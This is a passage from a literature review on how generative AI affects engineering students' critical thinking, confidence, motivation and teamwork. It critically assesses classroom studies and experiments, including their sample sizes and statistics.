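The weaker memory is easier to interpret, and it fits the argument that people learn less from work they hand over. But remembering an essay is different from judging an argument. Lee and colleagues also call the evidence largely inconclusive for "digital amnesia", the older fear that outsourcing information work to computers harms memory. The essay study is therefore a reason to test students' unaided reasoning after months of AI use, but it doesn't show what such a test would find.

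### What teachers expect

Many college teachers already expect AI to weaken students' critical thinking. *The AI Challenge* (2026) reports a survey of 1,057 American college faculty that Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities ran in late 2025. Asked how far AI may diminish students' critical thinking in future, 66% answered "a lot" and 24% "some", which together make up the widely quoted figure of 90%. Another 2% answered "not at all".

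AAC&U and Elon University (2026) call their survey national in the summary, but state in the methodology note that it is non-scientific and that its results do not generalise to all faculty. The largest group of respondents, 37%, taught arts and humanities, and engineering is not in the list of disciplines. About a quarter of respondents did not use generative AI.

About 61% of these teachers thought that AI would enhance and customise learning at least to some extent, so many of them must expect both benefits and harm, much as respondents to the 2023 Texas A&M survey did. Teachers' views carry some weight because they see students' work every week, but they rarely see what the same students would have done without AI.

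Students are less worried about themselves, although they were asked a narrower question. 张 reports that in a 2026 survey of more than 8,000 students worldwide, about 20% of those who used AI said they now found it harder to solve problems without it.

### Using AI as a thinking partner

If students accept AI's answers too easily, teachers could set it up to make them question more. Some laboratory results support this. Lee and colleagues cite one experiment in which people judged logic better when the AI phrased its explanations as questions. In another, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they had to wait before seeing the AI's answer. Both experiments measured how people reasoned while they were using the AI, so they don't show whether the improvement would last without it.

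Zahra and colleagues tried the idea for a whole semester in 2025, in an undergraduate statistics course at an American public university. In their "constraint-first" approach, students had to think about a problem on their own, then discuss it with ChatGPT, then report what had changed in their thinking. The instructors prompted the chatbot to act as a Socratic questioner. Students submitted their chat logs with their homework, and the instructors awarded about five points per assignment for how well they had used the AI.

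Fourteen students completed the measures before and after the course. Ten of them were in their first year, and most were enrolled in the college of education. Their average Watson-Glaser results, as percentiles, were:

| Skill | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions | 44.4 | 36.7 | 0.199 |
| Evaluating arguments | 36.1 | 35.9 | 0.987 |
| Recognising assumptions | 32.7 | 36.5 | 0.451 |

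All three changes could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the pilot would have missed most real effects. It had a good chance of detecting an improvement only if the average gain was at least about 0.8 standard deviations of the students' individual changes, which is a large gain for one course. The pilot also had no control group.

Students' self-ratings rose sharply. They felt more confident on all ten items about statistics and AI use, as they might after any statistics course. Their self-rated AI literacy rose on eight of nine scales, or seven after correcting for multiple comparisons. On the scale for understanding AI, for example, the average rose from 34 to 52 out of 60.

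Scores hardly changed on the scale covering resistance to persuasion by AI. Zahra and colleagues think this result and the flat Watson-Glaser scores reflect the same missing skill, since both measures involve evaluating claims. But students had rated themselves at 25.4 out of 30 on that scale before the course, so they had little room to report an improvement.

The way students used ChatGPT, as recorded in the chat logs, may explain why the questioning approach seemed to have little effect. Most often, students wrote their own answers and then asked ChatGPT whether they were right. Many pasted its reply below their own work without using it. A few had it answer the reflection questions for them. Others built on its replies; one asked, "can outliers affect a sample of 12 more than a sample of 1,000?" An AI classifier that agreed with human coders on 82% of a test sample identified only 51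 of the students' 442 messages as asking for this kind of higher-order thinking. The share of such messages did not rise steadily over the semester.

Using a chatbot to check an answer after working it out is reasonable, since students still make the first attempt themselves. But it gives them little practice in disagreeing with the chatbot, especially when it is usually right. Zahra and colleagues plan to award marks for visible disagreement with the AI and to set tasks that expose its mistakes. They also want to change how it ends its messages, because ChatGPT often closed with a question such as "Does that make sense?", and students tended to say yes and move on.

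Students may resist AI tools that demand more of them. 张 reports that Yan Lixiang, an education researcher at Tsinghua University, found that some students disliked tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning and compare answers. They preferred ChatGPT, which gave them the answer.

The result closest to engineering is more positive but relies on self-report. *A Systematic Review of Responses, Attitudes, and Utilization Behaviors on Generative AI* describes a university network management course where students rated their own critical thinking significantly higher after the course introduced an AI assistant. A harder test would be to see whether they could find the fault in a network design without the assistant.

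## What does AI help do to self-efficacy and intrinsic motivation?

Students tend to report more confidence and interest when they work with AI. But most studies measure this during the assisted work or just after it, and the few results from people who return to working alone are less favourable. Two older psychological theories suggest why confidence and interest might differ between the two situations.

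### What the theories predict

In 1977, the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people judge whether they can do a task from four kinds of evidence, which he made the basis of his theory of self-efficacy: their own past successes and failures, watching others like them do it, other people's encouragement, and bodily signs such as a racing heart. Past success counts most, provided people credit it to their own skill and effort. If they put it down to luck or outside help, they learn little from it about what they can do. Bandura also thought that people who have had only easy successes give up quickly when they meet difficulty.

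On this account, a chatbot's effect on Ines depends on whether she credits herself or the chatbot for a correct beam design. If the chatbot did the work and she knows it, she has no reason to feel more capable of designing a beam alone. She may even feel less capable after watching it do in seconds what she finds hard. If she follows its solution easily and assumes she could have produced it, her confidence will rise but her skill won't. If she does the calculation herself and the chatbot only reminds her to check the sag, the success is mostly hers, so her confidence and skill should both rise.

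The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which holds that people do a task for its own sake when it meets three needs: **autonomy** (acting by their own choice), **competence** (feeling effective) and **relatedness** (feeling connected to and supported by other people).

AI help could serve each need or undermine it. Ines can ask a chatbot anything at midnight, which gives her more control over how she studies, but if it also plans the solution, she has little left to decide. Quick feedback can make her feel effective, but if the chatbot gives her a finished answer, she has no chance to do the work herself. The chatbot may feel like support when no teacher is available, or it may replace a conversation with a classmate. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* applies the theory to delegation and argues that students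 who hand over planning, monitoring and evaluation lose some of their sense of control and, with it, some intrinsic motivation.

Sadri and Kittur (2026), in *Exploring the Influence of Generative AI on Engineering Students' Learning Experience*, looked for the three needs in interviews with three students at a large American university. An environmental engineering student liked being able to ask about a faulty line of code without planning around office hours or worrying about offending a professor. A data science graduate student agreed to build a web app, which was outside his field, because he knew ChatGPT could supply the code. A mechanical engineering student used ChatGPT to make up for professors being harder to reach than at the community college he had transferred from.

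The graduate student also warned that if you rely on ChatGPT too much, you can do the task but "you won't know as much as you should". Sadri and Kittur describe this as a tension between competence in doing and competence in knowing. Two of the three students did not feel that AI had made them more engaged in learning overall. The paper concludes that generative AI is a "vital psychological support system" for engineering students, but three volunteers are far too few to support that conclusion. The interviews are more useful as examples of how a chatbot can meet each need.

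### Confidence with the AI and confidence without it

A student may be sure that she can design a good beam with a chatbot but doubt that she can do it alone. Researchers call both beliefs self-efficacy, but many measure only students' confidence in what they can do with a chatbot.

*Enhancing techno-mathematical literacy and AI self-efficacy in engineering education* (2025) measured AI self-efficacy in 156 students of computer, electrical, mechanical or civil engineering at a Turkish state university. For six weeks, the students attended a weekly session of about three hours, where they used ChatGPT and Gemini to analyse data, explain differential equations and work on problems in groups. Their average score on a 22-item AI self-efficacy questionnaire rose from 84.92 to 92.62 out of 110.

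Students can be expected to feel more confident about using AI after practising with it for 18 hours. The questionnaire did not measure whether they felt able to solve the same problems alone. The study also had no control group, so the rise in confidence could partly reflect the rest of the term's teaching. The statistics are inconsistent too. The averages and spreads in the paper imply a *t* value of at least 6.9 for the change, but the paper reports 3.2, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

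The two kinds of confidence may also be linked to AI use in opposite directions. In the proof-based mathematics course that Chen and colleagues studied, students who started with lower self-efficacy sent more messages to the AI chatbot. Each additional 100 messages was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the next exam, after allowing for earlier results. By contrast, in the survey of STEM students by Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, students more confident with technology used AI more. An engineering student who is good with computers but unsure of her mechanics may therefore have two reasons to use a chatbot.

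In Chen and colleagues' data, students with lower self-efficacy used the chatbot more, and students who used it more scored lower on the exam, but this indirect link was weak. One point less self-efficacy corresponded to 0.62 fewer exam points through chatbot use. Students who found that part of the course hard may also have asked more questions and scored lower for that reason. But use of a second tool in the same course, which commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt, was not linked to lower scores.

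### Does confidence change after working with AI?

In *How Far Are We?*, Choudhuri, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 22 software engineering students about their self-efficacy before and after three programming tasks. Eleven students, chosen at random, could use only ChatGPT (GPT-4), while the other 11 could use any online resource except generative AI. All the students had 40 minutes to fix faulty functions, tidy up poor code and submit their changes to a shared repository.

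Self-efficacy did not change significantly in the ChatGPT group (p = 0.214) or in the control group (p = 0.7). These tests compare each group with itself, so they don't directly show whether the ChatGPT group did better or worse than the control group. With 11 people, such a test would also usually miss any change that wasn't very large. Although its overall self-efficacy did not change significantly, the ChatGPT group became less confident about understanding Python code and more confident about tidying it up. Performance followed the same pattern, with the ChatGPT group tending to do worse than the control group at fixing functions and better at tidying code.

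The ChatGPT group was more frustrated (p = 0.008), largely because of the tool's mistakes. For example, ChatGPT invented features of a weather-data library and led one student to check drivers when the real problem was missing imports. Two students began to doubt themselves, one wondering whether the question had been wrong. Better models have probably removed much of this. In the Munich programming trial by Bassner and colleagues, students with AI were less frustrated than those without it.

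In a smaller study, *Student-AI Interaction*, Amoozadeh, Nam and colleagues (2024) watched beginners work on three programming tasks with ChatGPT available, and recorded self-efficacy before and after for ten of them. One student pasted in each task, submitted ChatGPT's answers and got everything right, yet her self-efficacy score fell from 2.58 to 1.75. Another student, who also got everything right but did most of the work herself, saw her score rise from 4.00 to 4.75. Amoozadeh and colleagues suggest that using AI raised her confidence. A simpler explanation, based on Bandura's theory, is that her confidence rose because she had succeeded mainly by her own effort. A third student, who used ChatGPT step by step but finished none of the tasks correctly, also lost confidence. These three cases fit the theory well, but they can't establish a pattern.

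Longer use gave a more positive result in a programming course. In *ChatGPT-enhanced self-regulated learning in programming education*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) assigned 83 second-year students to three groups for seven weeks. A control group of 27 had ordinary teaching, 30 used ChatGPT, and 26 used ChatGPT with strategies for self-regulated learning (planning, monitoring and reviewing one's own study).

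| Outcome | Result | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Higher with ChatGPT than in the control group (p < 0.05) | 5% |
| Engagement | Higher with ChatGPT than in the control group (p < 0.01) | 12% |
| Motivation | Higher still with the strategies (p < 0.01) | 9% |
| Self-efficacy | Higher with the strategies (p < 0.001) | 15% |
| Programming knowledge | No significant difference (p = 0.79) | – |

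Self-efficacy rose most clearly among students who used ChatGPT and also learned strategies for managing their own study. But no group learned the strategies without ChatGPT, so the strategies alone might have produced the gain. The students also became more confident and more motivated without learning measurably more programming than the control group, so a rise in confidence does not necessarily mean that students have learned more.

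Shao and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI an academic equalizer?*, studied 200 STEM undergraduates doing a scientific writing task. Students who had the DeepSeek chatbot reported higher self-efficacy and intrinsic motivation than those with traditional support, and the difference was larger for low achievers. The paper therefore presents AI as an equaliser. AI may equalise confidence, but these students gave their ratings after producing a text with DeepSeek's help, and some may have been rating that text rather than their own ability. Shao and Wang acknowledge that such confidence may depend on strong AI support.

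### Motivation during the work and after it

Students often enjoy working with AI, as Contractor and Reyes found at Middlebury, and many say it motivates them. In *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026), a survey of students in the humanities and social sciences, 65% said AI had made them more motivated to learn actively, 22% saw almost no change and 13% felt less motivated.

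Students' answers about their motivation may reflect interest in the technology as much as in the subject. *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* deliberately combines the two in its measure of intrinsic motivation, on the grounds that students who use AI for coursework feel both. A student who enjoys trying out chatbots but finds statics dull could score well on this measure.

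*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that found no clear effect of ChatGPT on intrinsic motivation. In the experiment, 117 university students wrote an essay and then revised it with access to ChatGPT, a human expert they could chat with, software that checked the essay against the marking criteria, or no extra help. The ChatGPT group improved its essays by about two points more than each of the other groups, but the groups did not differ significantly in intrinsic motivation, in how much they had learned about the topic or in how well they could apply it elsewhere. With about 29 students per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on any of these last three outcomes.

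Fan and colleagues' paper is better known for the phrase in its title, **metacognitive laziness**, which they use to mean depending on AI to plan, monitor and judge one's work. Their evidence is a record of what students did on screen. Students with ChatGPT went back and forth between their essay and the chatbot, while those with no help moved more between their essay, the reading and the instructions.

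The two groups did work differently, but this is weak evidence of laziness. The ChatGPT group looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often than the group with no help, and the two groups did about the same amount of planning and monitoring. Only the group with the checking software evaluated its essays more. Fan and colleagues also say they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness, and in the abstract they write only that AI may "potentially trigger" it. Later accounts are less careful. For example, *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* cites this experiment in arguing that offloading can stunt intrinsic motivation, although the experiment found no difference in motivation.

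In four experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues measured how people felt about working alone after using ChatGPT. Participants did workplace tasks such as drafting an email, writing a Facebook post or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) reports that intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20% among those who switched from using ChatGPT to working without it. *The generative paradox* (2026) adds that the experiments had 3,562 participants, and that AI improved the work people did with it but the improvement did not reliably carry over to the work they did alone.

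The researchers think people felt less connected to their work when they were not fully in charge of it. This fits self-determination theory but doesn't fully explain the result, because the drop came on a task where people were in charge again. Participants may have found it tedious to write a whole email after seeing ChatGPT draft something similar in seconds. That feeling might wear off within an hour, or it might return every time a student closes the chatbot and starts a problem by hand.

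The finding is compatible with the Middlebury result, because people can enjoy an assisted task and then be bored by an unassisted one. In the closest later evidence, from Liu and colleagues, participants who lost their chatbot skipped more reading questions than people who had never had one. But skipping is a sign of low persistence, and people can give up on a task for reasons other than boredom.

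The results may not carry over fully to engineering students. Few people enjoy writing performance reviews, but some students chose engineering because they like solving problems. These students may have more interest to lose, or AI help may be less likely to weaken it. The kind of help probably matters too, since only the tutor that gave hints raised intrinsic motivation in the Munich trial.

### Anxiety

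There is little direct evidence on test anxiety, one of the eight topics in the 2023 Texas A&M survey. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, students with no extra help reported the most pressure and tension while revising, but the overall differences between groups were not significant. AI can also create a new worry. The environmental engineering student Sadri and Kittur interviewed feared that detection software would flag an essay written without AI, and that they could lose a scholarship as a result.

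These studies measured students' feelings during coursework, not exams. Bandura's theory suggests those feelings could differ between the two. A student whose confidence depends on having a chatbot may feel calm all term and then anxious in an exam where she can't use it.

### When confidence and skill come apart

Whether high confidence is good for a student depends on its accuracy. **Calibration** is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across many judgments is right about 70% of the time (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026).

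Suppose that in September Ines tries ten beam problems without AI. Before seeing her marks, she estimates her chance of being right at 50% on average, and she gets five right. She then practises all autumn with a chatbot that supplies the difficult steps. In December, she tries ten similar problems alone, estimates her chance at 80% and again gets five right. Her self-efficacy has risen by 30 percentage points but her unaided performance has not changed, so she has gone from being well calibrated to being overconfident.

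This matters because an engineer has to decide when to ask for help. Imagine that Ines takes her December skills into a first job. Having a senior colleague check a design takes one hour and catches any mistake. If she doesn't ask, a mistake comes to light later and costs four hours of rework. If *p* is her chance of being right, asking saves time whenever

(1 − *p*) × 4 > 1, which means *p* < 0.75

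She would ask if she still put her chance of being right at 50%, as she did in September. By December her estimate is 80%, so she expects to lose only 0.8 hours per design by not asking, and she goes ahead. But her real chance is still 50%, so she loses an average of two hours per design. Over ten designs, her misplaced confidence leads to 20 hours of rework instead of ten hours of checking. The consequences could be far worse if nobody finds the mistake before construction.

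Too little confidence also wastes time. If her classmate Tomás gets 90% of his designs right but thinks he gets 60% right, he will ask for a check every time. Over ten designs, he will spend ten hours on checks to save about four hours of rework.

People seem to overestimate how well they do with AI. *The generative paradox* describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which 698 people solved logical reasoning problems. AI made their answers more accurate, but they thought they had done considerably better than they had. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, they gained about three points and overestimated their scores by about four. However, they were judging how well they did with AI, while Ines's mistake is about what she can do alone.

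*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ratings of their own understanding with their unaided quiz scores. The students were studying electrical and computer engineering at the University of Tehran and took a four-week probability course. Some practised without AI, some used it freely, and some used it after training to treat it as a fallible tutor, ask for one step at a time and check its answers. Students rated their understanding from 1 to 10 after each topic, and the researchers multiplied the rating by ten to compare it with the quiz score.

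| Practice | Last quiz, without AI (out of 100) | Self-rating minus quiz score | Correlation of final self-rating with exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | +17 | 0.75 |
| AI, unguided | 57 | −14 | 0.25 |
| AI, guided | 73 | −1 | 0.90 |

Students who used AI freely were underconfident by the end, the opposite of Ines's error. Bandura's theory can explain this if they credited the AI with their successes during practice. But students rated their understanding rather than predicting their scores, so the size of each gap means less than the correlation in the last column. Among students who used AI freely, those who felt they understood the course best did only slightly better in the exam than the others, so their own judgment was a poor guide to who needed help.

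The evidence is only suggestive. Amanlou and colleagues analysed 37 students, did not assign them to groups at random, and moved two students each way between the AI groups based on how they had actually used the tool. Students who use AI carefully may also be better at judging themselves.

Calibration, like spotting AI errors, is probably hardest for students new to a subject. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) cites research in which stronger or better-calibrated beginners could ignore poor suggestions, while struggling ones went further astray. It recommends that students practise on AI output that is correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong, and use tests, measurements or documentation to determine which it is.

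Training may help students judge how well they use AI. In *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025), computing students' confidence in using AI for learning was not reliably related to their skill at it before a training session. Afterward, more confident students tended to be more skilled. The study measured confidence in working with AI, though, and a student could judge that skill accurately but still misjudge how well she would design a beam without AI.

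## Does AI help or hinder learning to work in a team?

Accreditors treat teamwork as a separate ability, but there is less evidence on how AI affects it than on how AI affects problem solving. AI can improve teams' work, and some students say they now ask each other for less help. Researchers have mostly measured the teams' work or asked for opinions, so they don't yet know whether students end up better or worse at working with people.

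### Five things that teammates do

Teamwork is too broad to observe directly, but a teacher can watch for five parts of it. The examples in the table come from a floor design by Ines's team of four, in which her beam and Tomás's ventilation ducts need the same space.

| Part of teamwork | Example | How AI could replace the practice | How AI could add to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing work | The four agree who designs what | They adopt a chatbot's plan without discussing who is good at what | They ask for a draft plan and correct it together |
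| Explaining one's reasoning | Ines tells Tomás why the beam must be deeper | She forwards an AI explanation that she couldn't defend | She rehearses with a chatbot that asks likely questions |
| Settling disagreement | Both need the same 30 millimetres | They let the chatbot decide | They ask for options they had missed, then decide themselves |
| Asking for and giving help | Tomás is unsure how to size a duct | He asks only the chatbot | He clears up the basics first and takes the hard part to Ines |
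| Sharing responsibility | Everyone checks the whole design | Each hands in AI output and assumes someone else has checked it | They have AI look for clashes and investigate each one |

AI reduces students' practice in teamwork when it lets them skip a conversation, and adds to it when it gives them more to talk about. For example, if Tomás asks a chatbot for help instead of his teammate Ines, he misses practice in asking and she misses practice in explaining.

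### Asking a chatbot before a classmate

For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American research universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that help between students now often passes through AI. One woman who never used AI asked friends for guidance and got AI-written code. Another student put friends' questions into ChatGPT and passed on the answers. When they thanked her, she felt she had done nothing.

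Eleven of the 17 students had noticed effects on their student community, such as isolation, which would leave the need for connection with others unmet. Some said that course chat groups had gone quiet. A fourth-year student on the board of an honour society saw much less contact between beginners and experienced students.

The students also described benefits. Two spent less time stuck, and one liked not having to read a person's tone or judge whether they were in a rush. But engineers have to make those judgments when they ask a busy colleague for help, so students who avoid them at university miss useful practice.

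Hou and colleagues describe the reported changes as anecdotal. They asked students how AI had affected their social interactions, which may have encouraged the students to look for effects. Nobody counted how often the same students asked classmates questions before ChatGPT, though old messages from course chat groups could provide that count. Even a large drop would not be entirely a loss, since some of the missing questions would have been about deadlines or typing errors.

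Other research also suggests that AI reduces direct collaboration in software teams. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes an earlier study in which students turned to AI before their teammates and collaborated less directly as a result. *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (2026), based on interviews with 13 software professionals at four companies, reports that developers increasingly consult AI instead of colleagues, which weakens mentoring.

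*When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a survey of 152 software professionals, is more encouraging. It suggests that people who use AI with discernment also consult colleagues. As with the surveys on critical thinking, it is unclear which habit leads to the other. The finding also may not apply to first-year students, because professionals tend to know which colleague to ask and many first-years have yet to meet anyone they could ask.

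### When a teammate's work comes from a chatbot

*LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects* (Kharrufa, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2024) studied second-year computing students at a British university who spent seven weeks building software in teams. The students could use AI for the code but not for the design report. Afterwards, 39 of them answered a survey and eight gave interviews.

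Many students thought that AI had helped their team. In the survey, 77% agreed that it let them finish the programming more efficiently. Some said that less experienced members could contribute more, or that the team had more time for design, testing and team skills. One team learned that a member would not do any work and concluded that, with AI, "we don't really need them". This may well have rescued the project, but it also let the others avoid confronting the missing member, which they may have to do with colleagues at work.

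The trouble came mainly from students submitting AI code they did not understand. A project manager who was otherwise enthusiastic about AI had to debug code that teammates had treated as a black box. Another student, whose teammates had not mentioned using AI, wrote, "I spent hours fixing code that was written by AI." In both cases, the people who submitted the code left someone else to explain it and take responsibility for it. These are students' recollections, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

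Hidden AI use also makes it harder to know what a teammate can do. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (Graf, Beinstingel and colleagues, 2026) followed 103 pairs of students who spent a month programming a computer game. Each student estimated three times how much of their own and their partner's programming involved AI. At the start, 24% of pairs disagreed substantially about who relied on it more, for example because each partner thought they were the heavier user. By the end, 14% did. Students mostly assumed that their partner used AI in the same way as they did.

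Pairs who disagreed more at the start tended to get slightly lower project marks, mainly if they had done badly on an earlier programming test. In the researchers' model, a disagreement just large enough to count as substantial goes with a mark about 3 points lower for a pair one standard deviation below average on that test. For a pair one standard deviation above average, it goes with almost no difference in marks. The misunderstanding may not have caused the lower marks, because partners who rarely talk would probably misjudge each other and also produce worse work.

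Students may also check AI output less in teams. Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Deliberate in Teams*, surveyed 96 students at Virginia Tech after three individual and three team assignments in the same data analytics course. Among students who had used AI, the share who ran tests on its output fell from 59.5% in individual work to 20.5% in teams. The first team assignment was a planning task with no code to test, which explains part of the drop. For the rest, the researchers suggest that students assumed someone else would catch the errors. But if a team gave all the testing to one member, the others would correctly report that they had run no tests.

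AI can also make it harder to divide the work. *How Do Software Engineering Students Use Generative AI in Real-World Capstone Projects?* (2026) warns that teammates who use different AI tools may produce inconsistent terms and diverging designs. It proposes that each team appoint an AI coordinator to keep tools and checks consistent.

All these projects involved software. In a building project, a clash between Ines's beam and Tomás's duct may go unnoticed until someone compares their drawings, so problems caused by AI work that nobody has explained could surface later and cost more to fix.

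### A chatbot as a member of the team

Some teachers have made a chatbot an official team member. *Virtual Teammates*, by Fatahi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial in three civil engineering courses at the University of Technology Sydney. In two of the courses, students could choose ChatGPT 3.5 as a "virtual teammate" for part of a report. The student acted as team leader, gave the chatbot a task, submitted the prompts and responses, and was responsible for correcting the result. Teachers used the same criteria to mark "critical analysis and engineering judgment" in every report.

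| Course | Students | Average mark with ChatGPT | Average mark without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil behaviour | 129 | 79 | 72 |
| Surveying | 210 | 86 | 82 |

Fatahi and colleagues conclude that the virtual teammate helped students develop critical evaluation skills. But students chose whether to use it, so those who did may have been stronger or keener. Only about 20% of the soil behaviour class, roughly 26 people, chose it, and marks varied so widely that a seven-point gap could be due to chance. Students also produced the marked work with ChatGPT's help, so the marks reflect assisted performance.

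The trial did not measure teamwork. In the two courses in the table, students worked either individually or with a chatbot. In the third course, geotechnical engineering, students worked in pairs with AI as the third member. They questioned three chatbots and checked the responses. Most found the tools useful, but there was no comparison group.

Fatahi and colleagues do suggest one benefit for teamwork. Students realised they had to give the chatbot clear and complete instructions, which human teammates also need. This benefit is plausible but untested. A human teammate may also misunderstand, miss a meeting or want a different part of the job, so a student who has led only a chatbot has not practised the hardest parts of leading people.

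A chatbot might also help a team settle disagreements. *Using Generative AI in Software Design Education* (2025) reports that some students thought AI had improved their teamwork, partly because they saw it as neutral. But if students let it decide who is right, they lose practice in resolving disagreements themselves, and its answer may depend on who typed the question. *To Use or to Refuse?* (2025) describes a better approach, in which one team on an engineering design project gave the same prompt to four chatbots and reviewed the responses together. If the responses differ, the students have to discuss which to believe.

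### Group discussion first, AI second

Qadir and Khan (2026), in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, planned a lesson in which students had to talk to each other before they consulted AI. They taught it over two 50-minute classes in each of two engineering courses at Qatar University in autumn 2025. In the networking course, the topic was the ethics of the internet. The main steps were:

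1. Pairs wrote questions about the topic, and groups of four or five sorted them and picked the most thought-provoking.
2. Each group asked a chatbot to summarise several perspectives on one of its questions.
3. The group drew a diagram that led from technical facts, through the underlying mechanisms and who controls them, to the consequences for people.
4. The group asked the chatbot what the diagram had missed, and judged whether the suggestions were any good.

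Of 140 students who completed a questionnaire, 50% preferred group work with AI, 29% AI alone, 16% studying alone and 4% group work without AI. One wrote, "AI made us faster, but our discussions made us smarter." The 4% is weak evidence against ordinary group work, because the lesson included little of it for students to compare. Familiarity with AI may also have affected their preferences. In the networking course, where students had been using a custom chatbot all term, 44% preferred AI alone, compared with 15% in the other course.

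Of the students, 49% thought that the timing of AI use (before, during or after group work) made a big difference to learning, and another 41% thought it sometimes mattered. The paper's abstract goes further, describing timing as "significantly affecting learning outcomes". But Qadir and Khan tried only one sequence, had no control group, and did not test what students had learned.

Their sequence is still worth a proper trial. Delaying access to the AI tutor did not help in the Berlin textbook experiment, but in a group, a delay gives students time to explain their ideas and disagree before they see a polished answer.

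### Better proposals at Procter & Gamble

The strongest experiment on AI and teams, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), studied 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods manufacturer, between May and July 2024. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, who worked together online. In a one-day workshop, each individual or pair developed a proposal for a real business problem. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or who had used AI.

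| Way of working | Proposals | Average quality, compared with alone without AI | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, without AI | 115 | +0.24 SD | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 SD | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 SD | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. For someone who already had AI, adding a human partner raised average quality by only 0.02 SD. Pairs with AI produced the largest share of top proposals, but their lead over pairs without AI could be due to chance (p = 0.190).

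When people worked alone without AI, research staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Pairs using AI also wrote more balanced proposals, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI kept one partner from dominating. But in many final proposals, more than 75% of the sentences came almost unchanged from the chatbot, so the balance may simply have come from its draft rather than from a better conversation.

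Pairs without AI seemed better at choosing between ideas. Everyone came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. The researchers think this is because human partners raise objections, whereas AI tends to agree. The ideas people chose with AI were still better on average, because all five tended to be better.

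The experiment measured the quality of the proposals, not whether anyone became a better teammate. The partners were mostly strangers who worked together for a day, and the researchers did not follow them into a later project without AI. A company may care only about the proposal, but on a degree course the report or design is partly a means of practising teamwork. A student who swaps a partner for a chatbot could hand in equally good work and miss that practice.

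### How to find out whether students become better teammates

To test this, a department could vary AI use in one project and measure teamwork in the next. Suppose it has 160 students in 40 teams of four. In autumn, a randomly chosen half of the teams may use AI freely and the other half work without it. In spring, everyone joins a new team for a project without AI. The department then compares the two groups of students on two measures:

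- **Peer ratings**: new teammates, who don't know which students had AI in autumn, rate each person on the five parts of teamwork. One question might be whether the person explained their design well enough for others to check it.
- **Observed behaviour**: trained observers watch recordings of meetings and count how often each student asks for help, explains a decision or helps to resolve a disagreement.

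Assessing students in new teams matters because former teammates might give high ratings to someone whose AI-assisted work earned the team a good mark. Peer ratings and observation also compensate for each other's weaknesses, since students may rate friends generously and observers see only what happens in meetings.

The trial would need many teams, because students who shared a team in autumn may have picked up similar habits. If teammates' later ratings correlate at 0.3, the 160 students provide only as much information as about 84 unrelated students, since 160 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 84. A trial in a single course could therefore easily miss a moderate effect.

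None of the studies reported here used either measure in a later project without AI. The closest thing to a controlled comparison of teamwork is *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* (2025), which studied elementary-school students. It found no significant difference in team engagement between groups with and without AI, but it rated the groups during the AI-assisted project.

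*Code, Commits, and Complexity in the GenAI Era* (Shakil, Brabrand and Denny, 2026) analyses project records from 260 final-year software teams in Auckland from 2021 to 2025. The typical project grew from about 3,400 lines of code in 2021–2023 to about 10,000 in 2024–2025. The code became more complex, but the proportion of comments, which programmers use to explain code to each other, did not rise. The researchers did not observe AI use, so they do not attribute these changes to AI. Such records also can't replace ratings or observation, because they show who submitted a piece of code but not whether that person could explain it to the rest of the team.

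## What have engineering teachers found in their own courses?

Many engineering teachers have written about AI in their own courses. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Construction Management Education*, Agha and Oluniyi (2026) searched for North American papers from 2015 to 2025 and found 111, all from 2023 or later. The main outlet was the American Society for Engineering Education (ASEE), whose annual conference publishes many such classroom reports.

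Few of these reports can show whether AI made students better engineers. *Understanding Undergraduate Students' Use of Generative AI for Learning in STEM* (Adeniranye, Brijmohan and colleagues, 2026), a review for the ASEE conference, reports that researchers most often start from models of technology acceptance, which predict whether people will adopt a tool from how useful and easy to use they find it. These models suit questionnaires but reveal little about what students can do after using AI. The review found no studies that followed students long enough to see how using AI during a degree affects their competence as professionals. Its search was not systematic, and it did not count how many studies used each design, so this is only a rough picture.

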